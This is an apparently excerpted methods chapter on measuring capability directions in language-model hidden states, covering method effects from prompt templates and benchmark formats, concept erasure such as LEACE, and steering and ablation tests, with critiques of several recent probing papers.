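*Method Effects and the Meaning of Measurement* defines the correlated-methods model for subjects who each supply one row of scores. Standard errors and tests of fit normally assume that these rows are independent. With hidden states, each row is usually an item, and items often come in groups. For example, rewriting 300 questions in three formats gives 900 rows, but if the versions of each question correlate at 0.8, those rows carry about as much information as 900/(1 + 2 × 0.8) ≈ 346 independent items.

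For requirement directions, the sample is even smaller. Most of their variance is between combinations of capability and format, and a design with three of each has only nine combinations, however many items it contains. Marsh and Bailey cite a guideline of at least 100 people, and preferably 200. The researcher can describe the nine combinations precisely but has little basis for conclusions about other formats.

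Errors are also less independent here than in psychology. A person answers different questions on each test, so a slip on one need not affect another. Here, all nine directions score the same hidden state, so an odd name or an unusually long number in the prompt can shift all nine scores. In a factor model, this shared error may then look like the effect of a trait or a method.

Treating the dimensions of the hidden state as cases is worse. A researcher who correlates the weights of two directions across 8,192 dimensions could report a standard error of about 0.01. But the dimensions are not a random sample, and if their effective number is about 100, as in the data of Ying and colleagues, the standard error is closer to 0.1.

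It is safer to resample whole questions, keeping all versions of each question together, and to refit the directions for each resample. The researcher can also repeat the analysis leaving out one benchmark style at a time, as *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* does with its models. If the capability share changes greatly when one style is left out, the result depends on that style.

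### When the prompt template changes the direction

Nobody seems to have estimated these components for capability directions, but two studies show what method effects can look like in hidden states. In the first, *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes to separate true statements from false ones in nine tasks, ranging from the locations of cities to sums with three operations. One prompt template contained only the statement. Another added the question "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it. The statements and their labels were the same in both templates.

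The two templates gave directions with low cosine similarity in the early and middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The directions became almost orthogonal for simple facts about cities, but were more similar in the last layers for arithmetic and for counting cities.

In the variance model, this is an interaction. If the template only added the same vector to every hidden state, the difference between the hidden states of true and false statements would stay the same, and so would the direction. Poulis and colleagues also subtracted the average hidden state before training each probe, which removes any such shift. The direction must therefore have changed because the template altered how the hidden states of true and false statements differ.

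Two templates can share a signal even when the cosines between their directions are low. Probes trained on the bare template still worked to some extent on the instructed one. Their AUROC fell somewhat for arithmetic but did not collapse. For simple facts it dropped sharply at particular layers, and for counting tasks the loss was consistently large.

#### What in the template matters

Poulis and colleagues attribute the change to the instruction to assess correctness, but their control experiments suggest that the word "Answer" also contributes. When they kept the question and removed "Answer:", the direction was again close to the one from the bare template. When they replaced the question with "Green table running bright" and kept "Answer:", the direction still had a low cosine with the bare-template direction at most layers, though not as low as with the real question. Changing the final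 colon to a full stop made little difference.

A likely explanation is that after "Answer:" the model is preparing its reply, so the probe may detect the planned reply as well as the truth of the statement. The experiment did not examine the models' replies, so it can't confirm this. Asking for an assessment does affect transfer between tasks. A probe trained on two-operation sums averaged an AUROC of 0.96 on simple facts when the prompt included this request, but transferred only weakly with the bare template. Control prompts without the request gave results similar to the bare template's.

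Directions from differently worded instructions were very similar to each other but differed much more from the direction for the bare statement. A researcher who compared only the instruction templates would have found strong agreement across "methods" and missed this difference.

#### An interaction that fades with depth

In the same study, Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variance in hidden states lay along two directions. This is close to what the variance model estimates, with affirmative and negated sentences as the methods. One direction separates true from false in both kinds of sentence, like a trait effect. The other reverses for negated sentences, like an interaction.

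At layer 7, the general direction explained about 10% of this variance and the reversing one about 38%. At layer 12 each explained about 33%, and by the middle layers the general direction explained more. Probes trained on affirmative sentences at layers 4 to 10 were almost perfect on new affirmative sentences but had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones. The share of a direction that is due to method can therefore change greatly between layers, so researchers should estimate it at several layers. These results come from models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and larger models may differ.

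### Separating the right option from the chosen one

Multiple choice adds another complication, because the hidden state contains information about the option the model is about to choose. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (Park, Pyun and Jo, 2026) trained two probes on the same hidden states. A knowledge probe predicted the correct option, and a prediction probe predicted the one the model would choose. Each probe has one weight vector per option, and these vectors span a subspace.

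Llama 3.1 8B chose the right option on 56.7% of TruthfulQA questions, and the knowledge probe did so on 76.3%. The probe's lead was 29.3 points on the age questions in BBQ but only 0.2 points on ARC-Challenge. On the three benchmarks where the probe and model disagreed most, the average angle between the two subspaces was 60° to 80° in the middle layers and close to 90° in the later ones, compared with 88.7° for random subspaces.

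Park and colleagues conclude that knowledge and prediction follow geometrically distinct directions. But like ordinary cosines, angles between subspaces ignore how the hidden states vary. When the researchers projected the hidden states onto both subspaces and compared the results, the two signals still had a good deal in common, with a similarity of 0.4 to 0.8 on a scale where 1 is full agreement and random subspaces stay below about 0.2.

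Across eight benchmarks, the angle was larger where the model's answers differed more often from the knowledge probe's, with a rank correlation of 0.976 in Llama and 0.619 in Qwen 2.5 7B. Part of this relationship follows from the labels. Qwen answered 90.9% of the ARC questions correctly, so the labels for the correct option and the chosen option were mostly the same, and two probes trained on them are bound to be similar.

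#### How much of the knowledge probe is method

The knowledge probe may also have learned that "undetermined" is often the right answer in BBQ, as it is for about half the questions. Llama chose that option in only 13% to 27% of cases, while the probe, which was trained on BBQ's own answers, chose it in 38% to 51%. Learning this pattern can raise a probe's accuracy even if the probe detects nothing the model knows about a particular question. Training the probe on BBQ questions where "undetermined" is right as often as abstaining is in some other benchmark would show how much of its accuracy advantage remains.

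Park and colleagues also tried to align the two subspaces while the model was answering. Their method, KAPPA, makes the smallest change to the hidden state that gives the prediction probe the same output as the knowledge probe. Applying it at six layers raised Llama's accuracy on TruthfulQA from 56.7% to 73.5%. Most subspaces transferred poorly between datasets, but those from TruthfulQA increased agreement on the BBQ age questions by 5.72 points. One of these benchmarks labels its options with numbers and the other with letters, so the subspaces represent more than particular answer symbols.

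The best test of whether subspaces from multiple-choice questions represent more than the question format is to remove the answer options. Qwen's accuracy on free-form TruthfulQA answers rose from 41.7% to 44.2% after a change at one layer using these subspaces. Accuracy rose by 0.2 points on the BBQ age questions and fell by 0.9 points on GSM8K, but Qwen was already right about 90% of the time on both, so it had little room to improve. The evidence for transfer to free-form answers therefore rests mainly on a gain of 2.5 points on one benchmark.

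## Removing benchmark style from hidden states

If much of a direction's variance comes from benchmark style, a researcher can remove the style from the hidden states instead of collecting new data. This method, known as erasure, edits the hidden states so that a linear probe can no longer predict which benchmark or format an item came from. The researcher then fits the capability direction to the edited states. Erasure does little harm when style and capability vary independently, but it also removes some capability information when they are correlated.

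### Three methods

| Method | Input | Operation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean subtraction | Hidden states and each item's benchmark | Subtract each benchmark's average from its items | Hidden states with the same average in every benchmark |
| Regression | Hidden states and format variables, such as prompt length | Predict every dimension from the variables and subtract the predictions | Hidden states with no linear relation to those variables |
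| LEACE | Hidden states and labels for a fitting sample | Project out the directions that correlate with the labels | A fixed map that can also edit new, unlabelled hidden states |

Subtracting each benchmark's average hidden state guarantees that no linear probe can identify the benchmark better than a constant guess, because all the averages become equal. It also deletes anything else that differs between the averages, which can be almost everything a probe uses. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, trained probes to separate factual from hallucinated answers in three models and three datasets. The average AUROC was 0.928 and fell to 0.503 when they subtracted each class's average. Mean subtraction therefore removes more from requirement directions than from correctness directions, as with the within-source correlation.

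Regression on benchmark labels gives the same result as mean subtraction, but it can also handle quantities such as length. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, removing the linear effect of prompt length lowered a probe's AUROC from 0.881 to 0.842, while length alone reached 0.657, so most of the probe's signal was not a linear effect of length. But regression removes only the linear effects of variables the researcher measured. If very short and very long prompts both differ from medium ones in the same way, a regression on length can miss the difference.

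LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, edits a hidden state *h* as follows:

*r*(*h*) = *h* − *S*^½ *P* *S*^−½ (*h* − *μ*),

where *μ* is the average hidden state and *S* the covariance matrix. Multiplying by *S*^−½ rescales the hidden states so that they vary equally in every direction. *P* then picks out the part that correlates with the labels, *S*^½ undoes the rescaling, and the formula subtracts the result from *h*. With *k* benchmarks, this removes at most *k* − 1 dimensions. *LEACE* proves that the edit equalises the class averages on the fitting data, and that no other affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) does so with a smaller mean squared change.

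For two classes, a simpler edit is to project out the difference between their average hidden states. *MidSteer* (2026) shows that LEACE reduces to this projection when the hidden states vary equally in every direction. Otherwise, the projection changes the hidden states more than LEACE does, but this may not matter to someone who only wants to read a direction. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) proves that projections that delete the same subspace lead to identical predictions from a new linear probe fitted without regularisation. The larger change matters more when the model continues computing from the edited states.

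### What stays behind

All three methods can leave traces that a nonlinear probe can detect. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li et al., 2026) applied LEACE to the outputs of four image models, using 85 pairs of facial attributes. On held-out images, newly trained linear probes for the erased attribute had an average AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.55, but small neural networks reached 0.86 to 0.90.

A linear direction can't use such traces at the edited layer, but later layers may make them linear again. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026), a property erased with LEACE was nearly as easy to read linearly after one more attention step as it was without erasure. To address this, researchers can fit LEACE at every layer in turn or use a nonlinear eraser, such as the autoencoder in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), though the autoencoder's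 guarantees depend on assumptions about the data.

Interactions between capability and format can remain detectable even to a linear probe. In the earlier example, arithmetic questions averaged 4 in multiple choice and 2 in free answers, but both formats averaged 2 overall, so there is no average difference between formats to subtract along that direction. A linear probe applied only to the arithmetic questions can still distinguish the formats.

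### What removal costs when capability and format are correlated

Suppose hidden states have two dimensions. The first is +1 for maths and −1 for logic, and the second is +1 for free answers and −1 for multiple choice. Each has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The first dimension alone separates maths from logic with an AUROC of 0.998. But in the researcher's data, 90% of the maths questions ask for a free answer and 90% of the logic questions are multiple choice, so capability and format correlate at 0.8.

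The average hidden state is then (0.8, 1) for free answers and (−0.8, −1) for multiple choice. The difference between the formats points partly along the capability dimension, because most free-answer questions are maths questions. Once she removes that difference, only one score is left, *h*₁ − 0.8*h*₂, with these averages:

| | Free answer | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | 0.2 | 1.8 |
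| Logic | −1.8 | −0.2 |

Both formats now average zero when weighted by the number of questions, as LEACE guarantees. But the average gap between maths and logic has shrunk from 2 to 0.72, and the AUROC has dropped to 0.73. If format and subject have a correlation of *ρ*, a share 1 − *ρ*² of the gap remains. If they are completely aliased, as in the experiment by Sahoo and colleagues, none of the gap remains.

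The edit also leaves the format detectable. Among maths questions, multiple choice now scores 1.6 points higher than free answers. He et al. prove that some leftover of this kind is unavoidable when two labels are correlated. An edit that equalises the averages across one label's classes and keeps a linear signal of the other label must leave the first label linearly readable within at least one class of the second.

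Holstege and colleagues designed an eraser that preserves the covariance between the hidden states and a chosen label, here the capability. In this example, it would scale up the remaining score until the average gap was 2 again, but the noise would grow by the same factor, so the AUROC would stay at 0.73.

Removing the direction found by a format probe can also remove information about capability. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) shows that a probe trained on the unwanted label also relies on features of the main task when the two are correlated.

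#### Estimating the format separately

The researcher can avoid this loss by estimating the format's effect from balanced data. If both formats contain the same mix of maths and logic, capability cancels out of the difference between the format averages. That difference is (0, 2), and removing it deletes only the second dimension. The balanced items can come from a separate dataset if format affects the hidden states in the same way there.

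If she has only the skewed data and it includes all four combinations, she can compare the formats separately within maths and within logic. Or she can regress the hidden states on capability and format together and subtract only the format part. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) uses joint regression to measure what each correlated feature contributes beyond the others. The estimate will be less precise than with balanced data of the same size. At a correlation of 0.8, its variance is 2.8 times as large.

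He and colleagues tested the within-class approach on chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital. They tried to erase information about whether a chest tube was present while preserving the information needed to detect a collapsed lung. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. Ordinary LEACE lowered the AUROC of a linear probe for collapsed lungs from 0.907 to 0.731. When the team estimated the tube's directions separately for images with and without a collapsed lung, AUROC fell only to 0.865. Among images with the same diagnosis, probes could detect the tube about equally well after either edit (0.771 and 0.767 for the stronger of a linear and a nonlinear probe). The approach helped much less on the facial attributes, most of which were weakly correlated.

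### Separating a judgment from the words that express it

In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (October 2026) tested a method that can remove interactions. They asked models whether a proposed answer was correct and changed only the instructions for replying. The model might have to reply "Yes" or "No", "True" or "False", or with a letter. Some instructions reversed the usual meanings, so that "No", "False" or "0" meant the answer was correct, and another asked whether the answer was *incorrect*.

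A correctness direction fitted under the ordinary Yes/No instruction, at the final layer just before the reply, had an average AUROC of 0.815 across 14 combinations of model and dataset. On the negated question, the average fell to 0.650. For Qwen2.5-14B on TriviaQA, AUROC fell from 0.859 to 0.174, so the direction ranked most pairs of correct and incorrect examples in the wrong order. That would happen if the direction mainly detected whether the model was about to say "Yes".

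#### Building the subspace

The method starts with pairs of hidden states for the same question and proposed answer under two different instructions. In most pairs, the instructions ask for different reply formats, chosen from Yes/No, True/False, A/B, B/A and a full sentence. The remaining pairs contrast an ordinary question with its negation and come from two other tasks: judging whether one statement follows from another and judging whether a response is safe.

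For each pair, Jang and colleagues subtracted one hidden state from the other. They then subtracted the average difference for each kind of pair and used singular value decomposition to find the directions in which the remaining differences vary most. To choose the number of directions, they split the data in half and kept the largest number for which every cosine between the two halves' subspaces was at least 0.95. The median number of directions was eight.

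If the columns of *E* are these directions and *w* is the correctness direction, the edited direction is (*I* − *EE*ᵀ)*w*. Building *E* doesn't require knowing which answers are right, although fitting *w* does.

#### Comparison with LEACE and iterative projection

The team also used LEACE to erase the instruction's identity and tried iterative nullspace projection, which is similar to the repeated projection Ying and colleagues used to separate general truth directions from specific ones. The table gives median AUROCs, which differ somewhat from the averages above.

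| Instruction | Original direction | After LEACE | After iterative projection | After removing the subspace | Direction fitted on this instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negated question | 0.694 | 0.695 | 0.689 | 0.805 | 0.811 |
| "No" means correct | 0.690 | 0.689 | 0.694 | 0.772 | 0.802 |
| "False" means correct | 0.675 | 0.674 | 0.688 | 0.783 | 0.809 |

LEACE probably failed because it removes differences between the instructions' average hidden states, which don't affect the AUROC within one instruction. The difference between right and wrong answers had changed across instructions, an interaction that the paired subspace can capture because it describes how an instruction's effect varies between items.

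The subspace also worked with new wordings. When the team estimated it from three wordings and tested it on two others, the median AUROC on the negated question was 0.788, compared with 0.727 for the original direction and 0.811 for a subspace estimated from the test wordings. With five unrelated new instructions, the average rose from 0.652 to 0.792 on the negated question and from 0.595 to 0.768 when "No" meant correct.

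Removing a random subspace with as many dimensions as the paired subspace left the direction's performance unchanged. This is a weak control, because the paired subspace contained about 51% of the direction's squared length, while eight random dimensions out of Qwen2.5-7B's 3,584 would contain about 0.2%. The leading principal components, the directions in which the hidden states vary most, are a more informative comparison. They contained 99% of the squared length, but removing them lowered the AUROC on the negated question by 0.087, while removing the paired subspace raised it by 0.093.

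#### Where the method gains little

Removing the subspace changed the average AUROC by between −0.005 and +0.013 on the seven ordinary reply formats, where the original direction already worked. When "0" meant correct, the gain was also small, from 0.787 to 0.809.

If labels are available, a simpler method works about as well. A direction fitted on labelled A/B and B/A examples had an AUROC of 0.794 on the negated question, compared with 0.802 for the subspace method. When "No" meant correct, the fitted direction was slightly better, at 0.789 compared with 0.781. Using an earlier layer also avoids most of the problem. Halfway through the network, the unedited direction had an AUROC of 0.783 on the negated question.

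The method also needs examples of the right kind of change. Without the negation pairs from the other tasks, the average on the negated question was only 0.733. A researcher who doesn't know how a new benchmark will differ from the old ones may not be able to supply suitable pairs.

These are correctness directions, and the changes concern only how the model should reply. A researcher could use the method for arithmetic by writing each problem in several formats and taking the differences between the versions. She couldn't use it for the source of a benchmark, because a GSM8K problem has no counterpart written for another benchmark.

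### Checking a removal

A probe trained before the edit may fail afterwards even if the format is still readable in another direction. *Refit the Probe* (2026) therefore recommends training a new probe on the edited hidden states. The new probe also needs items that were not used to fit the eraser. He and colleagues' linear probes scored exactly 0.5 on the images used to fit LEACE, but the mathematics requires that score, so it does not show whether the erasure works on new images. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) uses one set of items to fit the eraser, another to train the new probe and a third to test it.

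For benchmark style, the test items should come from benchmarks that were not used to fit the eraser. A probe can't identify a benchmark that was absent from its training data, so the test is whether it can distinguish multiple-choice items from free-answer ones. The researcher should run this test separately for each capability, with both a linear and a nonlinear probe, because the overall score can be near 0.5 even when style information remains, as in the two-dimensional example.

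A researcher who removes benchmark style from hidden states also has to show that the capability is still readable, by fitting a new capability probe and comparing its AUROC before and after the edit on held-out items with balanced formats. On skewed data, a drop could just mean that the probe can no longer use format as a shortcut.

The usual control is to remove a random subspace with the same number of dimensions. Because such a subspace may contain almost none of the variance, *World Properties without World Models* (2026) uses a random subspace large enough to remove as much variance as the real edit. It also repeats the removal with the explanatory data assigned to the wrong items. If either control has the same effect on the capability probe as the real edit, the researcher can't attribute that effect to removing the format.

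A researcher who puts the edited hidden states back into the model should check that the model still works. *LEACE* erased part-of-speech information at every layer of LLaMA 7B, which raised the model's prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Random erasure left the error at 0.69, and an older linear eraser raised it to 3.24. Some damage was to be expected, because a model needs grammar to predict text. A similar increase after erasing benchmark style would suggest that the edit had removed more than style.

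### Removal or balanced training

The alternative is to leave the hidden states unchanged and train the probe on data in which format and capability are uncorrelated. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, compared the two approaches in two language models, though for properties of texts rather than capabilities. One probe was trained to distinguish surgeons' biographies from nurses', with gender as the unwanted attribute. Klein changed only the gender of each biography's subject and measured how much the probe's score changed, as a share of the gap between its scores for surgeons and nurses.

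When occupation and gender matched the stereotype in 90% of the training data, the share in Qwen2.5-7B was 0.22 for an ordinary probe and 0.07 for a probe trained after erasing gender. The two probes predicted occupation equally well. For product reviews, where first-person wording was the unwanted attribute, erasure lowered the share from 0.17 to 0.07. Balanced training without erasure kept the average shift within 0.08 of zero for the most accurate probes in both settings. Erasure did not lower the share to zero, perhaps partly because only about 200 of the 2,000 training texts broke the pattern, which makes the unwanted direction hard to estimate.

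Balanced training doesn't always remove the effect. In restaurant reviews, changing the opinion of the food still moved Klein's "service" scores by up to 0.28 of the gap in Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 0.46 to 0.89 after training on correlated data. The food and service directions had cosine similarities of 0.65 to 0.83, so a probe for one could respond to the other even though the labels were uncorrelated.

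Balanced training works better when a researcher can write or collect every combination of capability and format. It doesn't require her to describe the format's effect in advance, and it worked for Devbunova's evaluation probe, which stopped classifying most rewritten chat requests as tests. Removal is more useful when she has to keep an existing direction, or when the unwanted variable is continuous and hard to balance, like prompt length. It also helps when she can easily produce several versions of each item but has few capability labels. If the directions for capability and format overlap, she can combine the two methods by estimating the format subspace from paired versions, removing it from the hidden states of a balanced dataset, and training the capability probe on the result.

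## Testing directions by steering and ablation across benchmarks

Even if a probe reads a capability accurately after balanced training and the removal of format, the model may not use what the probe reads. To test whether it does, a researcher has to change the hidden states while the model is answering and see whether the answers change. She can steer the model by adding a multiple of the probe's direction to the hidden states, or ablate the direction by subtracting each hidden state's component along it.

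### Why a readable direction may do nothing

Suppose the later layers turn a hidden state *h* into a preference for the right answer, *r·h*, where *r* is a fixed vector. Real layers aren't linear, but this is a reasonable approximation for small changes. Across a pool of items with covariance *S*, the correlation between the scores of a direction *w* and this preference depends on *w*ᵀ*Sr*. Steering changes the preference by

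*r*·(*h* + *αw*) − *r·h* = *α*(*r·w*),

which does not involve *S*. A direction's predictive power therefore depends on how the hidden states vary, but its effect in steering does not.

In the earlier two-dimensional example, the hidden states had variances of 9 and 0.01. Let *r* be (1, −5). The direction (5, 1) correlates at 0.99 with the model's preference, but *r·w* is 5 − 5 = 0, so neither steering along it nor ablating it changes the preference. The direction (1, 5) correlates at 0.95, yet steering along it lowers the preference, because *r·w* is 1 − 25 = −24. A similar mismatch may explain why the general truth direction of Ying and colleagues classified statements well in every dataset, but steering with it made answers slightly worse.

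An ablation that changes nothing can also be misleading, because later layers can rely on another direction that carries the same information as the one removed.

### The intervention matrix

Ablation can turn the multitrait-multimethod matrix into a causal test. The researcher ablates the direction for multiple-choice arithmetic while the model answers items from all nine combinations of capability and format, and records the change in accuracy for each combination. Repeating this for all nine directions gives a table of 81 effects. Unlike a table of correlations, this table need not be symmetric. For example, ablating an arithmetic direction might harm performance on logic problems that contain sums, even if ablating a logic direction leaves arithmetic intact.

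Raw changes in accuracy are not comparable across formats because guessing scores differ. A fall from 85% to 55% removes half of a model's advantage over guessing on four-option questions, where guessing scores 25%, but only about 35% of that advantage on free-answer questions, where guessing scores about zero. The invented values below are therefore the shares of above-chance accuracy that the model loses after ablating the direction for multiple-choice arithmetic.

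| What the direction represents | Multiple-choice arithmetic | Arithmetic in other formats | Logic and recall in multiple choice | Logic and recall in other formats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Multiple choice | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.05 |
| That combination only | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Nothing specific (plain damage) | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.37 |

The first column is the same in every row, so a test on the direction's own benchmark can't distinguish the four cases. Subtracting the last column from the two middle ones gives rough estimates of the capability and format effects. The estimated capability effect is 0.29 in the first row and 0.01 in the last, while the estimated format effect is 0.02 in both.

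Damage is rarely as even across benchmarks as in the last row. Suppose an ablation raises the chance of an error from 1% to 3% per step. Accuracy on one-step recall questions falls from 99% to 97%, but accuracy on ten-step calculations falls from 90% to 74%. A researcher might conclude that she had found an arithmetic direction, even though any disturbance of that size would have had the same result.

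When steering, a researcher can reverse the sign of the direction to separate its directional effect from damage to the model. Damage should lower accuracy whether the direction is added or subtracted, while a direction that the model uses should have opposite effects. Half the difference between the two changes estimates the directional effect, and half their sum estimates the damage. When Cho and colleagues steered Qwen2-7B with a TruthfulQA direction, the error rate rose by 5 points with one sign and fell by 4 with the other. That gives a directional effect of 4.5 points and damage of 0.5, but only on TruthfulQA, the benchmark that supplied the direction.

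### Correctness signals that barely affect answers

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) tested whether models use the correctness information in their hidden states. They gave 800 questions to 16 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, drawing 200 questions each from GSM8K, ARC-Challenge, TruthfulQA and HellaSwag. They trained a probe to predict which questions one model got right, then applied it to the hidden states of other models, where its accuracy averaged 66%.

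Always predicting the more common outcome would have scored 62.9%, so the transferred probe beat that baseline by about three points. Pooling four benchmarks may explain some of the gain, because if models make more errors on one benchmark than another, a probe can predict errors by detecting which benchmark a question comes from. The paper also doesn't explain how a probe fitted to one model can score hidden states with a different number of dimensions.

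Usama and Chang then removed the subspace that best predicted correctness and counted how many answers changed. On the five questions that all 14 smaller models had answered correctly, 1.5% of answers changed, which is about one answer if they tested all 14. When they repeated the test on eight models, with 60 to 100 correctly answered questions each, 5.5% of answers changed, with a range of 3% to 7%. They conclude that the models encode correctness without using it.

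The small effect is consistent with that conclusion but doesn't establish it. The paper doesn't report retraining a probe after the ablation, so correctness may have remained readable in other directions. It also doesn't compare the result with ablating a random subspace of the same size, so even the 5.5% effect (three to six answers per model) may only reflect a small disturbance. A correctness direction may also just encode that a question is hard. Deleting that information wouldn't make the question easier, so we can learn little from this result about directions for capabilities such as arithmetic.

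Damaging a model can easily produce large effects. Usama and Chang zeroed single attention heads in six models, and zeroing the most influential head in Qwen 2.5 1.5B changed 63% of its answers. They attribute this to the head's general importance, not to anything specific about correctness.

### Removing abilities from a model's weights

In *Benchmark Profiling*, Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025) built a table much like the intervention matrix, but they removed weights instead of directions. They defined ten abilities, including quantitative reasoning, deductive reasoning and long-term knowledge, and had OpenAI's o4-mini write 2,000 four-option questions for each.

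They then estimated how much the model's loss *L* on one ability's questions would change if they set a single weight *θ* to zero. To a first approximation, the change is −*θ*·∂*L*/∂*θ*, and its absolute value is the weight's importance for that ability. They computed the gradients while fine-tuning the model on the questions, then discarded the fine-tuned version. In the original model they zeroed the most important 1.024% of the weights in the MLP layers, which process each token separately. Finally, they ran the altered model on ten standard benchmarks and computed an Ability Impact Score,

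(*P* − *P*ₐ) / (*P* − *P*꜀),

where *P* is the original accuracy, *P*ₐ the accuracy after the ablation and *P*꜀ the accuracy of guessing.

In Llama 3.1 8B, few of the results match the benchmarks' names. The model lost 6.0% of its above-chance accuracy on GSM8K, a math benchmark, without the weights for quantitative reasoning, but 9.1% without those for long-term knowledge. Quantitative reasoning tied for sixth among the ten abilities in its effect on GSM8K. On Natural Questions, a trivia benchmark, accuracy fell most without the weights for spatial reasoning. Kim and colleagues conclude that most benchmarks draw on a mixture of abilities.

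General damage could explain much of the same table. Differences between benchmarks account for 76% of the variation among its 100 scores, and differences between abilities account for only 2%. The remaining 22% combines noise with any specific link between an ability and a benchmark, and comes mostly from one coding benchmark, HumanEval.

The losses also vary with the answer format. The average loss over the ten ablations was 7% to 19% on the four benchmarks that require written answers and 1% to 4% on the six multiple-choice benchmarks. Kim and colleagues interpret the large losses on code as evidence that programming needs many abilities, but writing a program or a worked solution also gives a damaged model many chances to make an error. Zeroing an equally large random set of weights would help decide between these explanations, but the paper reports no such control.

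In another comparison in the paper, the researchers removed attention weights as well as MLP weights, and two ablations had nearly the same effect on GSM8K. Accuracy fell from 77% to 9% when they removed the weights for quantitative reasoning, and to 10% when they removed those for contextual recall. The published scores also need checking, because the accuracies in this comparison imply that accuracy on Natural Questions fell by 24% without the quantitative MLP weights, while the main results put the loss at 7%.

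#### Do the ability questions share a method?

o4-mini wrote all ten sets of questions in the same four-option format, so any weight that helps answer its multiple-choice questions could rank highly for every ability. Ten experts matched 92.2% of a sample of questions to the intended ability, which is evidence that the questions' content is appropriate but not that the important weights differ between abilities. Kim and colleagues describe the clusters of weights as distinct but don't report their overlap, which would be about 1% for random sets of this size.

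Performance fell least on the multiple-choice benchmarks, where it should have fallen most if the ablations had mainly removed the ability to handle answer options. So any shared weights probably do something broader, such as keeping a long answer coherent. Writing each ability's questions in a second format, and ablating only the weights that are important in both formats, would remove some of this method variance.

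### Steering that carries over to other benchmarks

Gains in accuracy are better evidence than losses, because random damage seldom improves a model. Le, Hua and Chawla (2026), in *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering*, fitted a steering vector on mathematics and found that it also helped with logic and code.

The researchers worked with four models of 1 to 4 billion parameters during reinforcement learning. Each model answered maths questions with and without a hint, which was the first half of a reference solution. The researchers trained a vector to be added at the middle layer. On prompts without the hint, it made the hinted answers more probable and the unhinted ones less probable. They didn't select answers by correctness. Afterwards, they compared each trained model's pass@8, the chance that at least one of eight attempts is right, with and without the vector.

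| Model | Competition maths | LogiQA (logic) | LiveCodeBench (code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | +3.8 | +9.1 | +2.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | +4.6 | +7.2 | +3.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | +3.7 | +4.3 | +2.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +4.7 | +3.7 | +1.5 |

The vector's effect clearly extends beyond the maths benchmarks, and possibly beyond mathematics. In both Qwen models, the gain was larger on logic than on maths. Le and colleagues interpret this as a shift towards better reasoning in general.

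Pass@8 makes the logic results hard to interpret because LogiQA has four options. Eight random guesses would include the right one 90% of the time (1 − 0.75⁸), so a model can raise its score by varying its answers more. Scores also depend on whether the scorer can parse the answers. On GPQA, which also has four options, the vector raised Llama 3.2 1B from 16.9% to 21.0%, but both figures are below the 25% expected from a single guess. Unless the model never saw the options, many of its answers were probably missing or unparseable. The gains on code are smaller but more convincing, because guessing a working program is practically impossible.

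#### Three reasoning types, one gain

Wang and Lei (2026), in *Knowledge Vector of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, built separate vectors for deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning, each from its own dataset. They prompted a model with and without advice on how to reason, and kept the questions on which it succeeded only with the advice. They then averaged the hidden states over each answer, trained a probe to separate successes from failures, and used the probe's weights as the steering vector.

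The three vectors had cosine similarities near zero, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the model represents the reasoning types in distinct directions. But all three raised Llama 3.1 8B's GSM8K score by similar amounts, from 76.3% to 78.3% (deductive), 77.8% (inductive) and 78.2% (abductive).

Vectors at right angles can have the same effect. If *r* is (1, 1), steering along (1, 0) and along (0, 1) raises *r·h* equally. In the intervention matrix, equal gains from all three vectors would count as evidence of something general, whether better reasoning or tidier answers. The gains might also be partly noise. They are between 1.5 and 2.1 percentage points. If steering changed whether one answer in ten was right, the standard error of a gain on GSM8K's 1,319 test questions would be √(0.10/1,319), or 0.9 points.

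### Better reasoning or longer answers

Steering can raise a score without improving the reasoning behind it, because

accuracy = (share of answers the scorer can read) × (accuracy among those).

If steering raises the share of readable answers from 80% to 95%, and 60% of readable answers are still correct, accuracy rises from 48% to 57%.

Dropping unreadable answers can itself raise accuracy, even if the model solves nothing new. Wang and Lei limited answers to 512 tokens and excluded unfinished ones from the accuracy of their deductive and abductive tests. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right, and steering makes it run out of space on ten that it would have got wrong. Its accuracy then rises to 50/90, or 56%. The deductive vector's gain on its own dataset was about that size, from 49.0% to 55.2%. On the abductive dataset, where the model chooses between two hypotheses, unsteered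 accuracy was 32%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. This suggests a problem with the answers' format or scoring, so the vector's seven-point gain there is in doubt.

Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed evidence on length and format. They steered one model with a direction taken from another. To transfer the direction, they gave both models the same questions, kept the main dimensions of variation in each model's hidden states, and fitted a linear map between the two sets of dimensions.

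Their first direction was the difference between hidden states under a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning and one asking for a direct answer. When transferred from Qwen1.5 14B to Qwen1.5 7B, it raised GSM8K accuracy with the direct prompt from 9.2% to 56.0%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning in the prompt reached 64.4%. Answers became much longer, and the longer ones were more often correct. Length is part of the effect because the direction makes the model write out its working. The result shows that a direction can switch on a way of answering, but not that the direction represents arithmetic.

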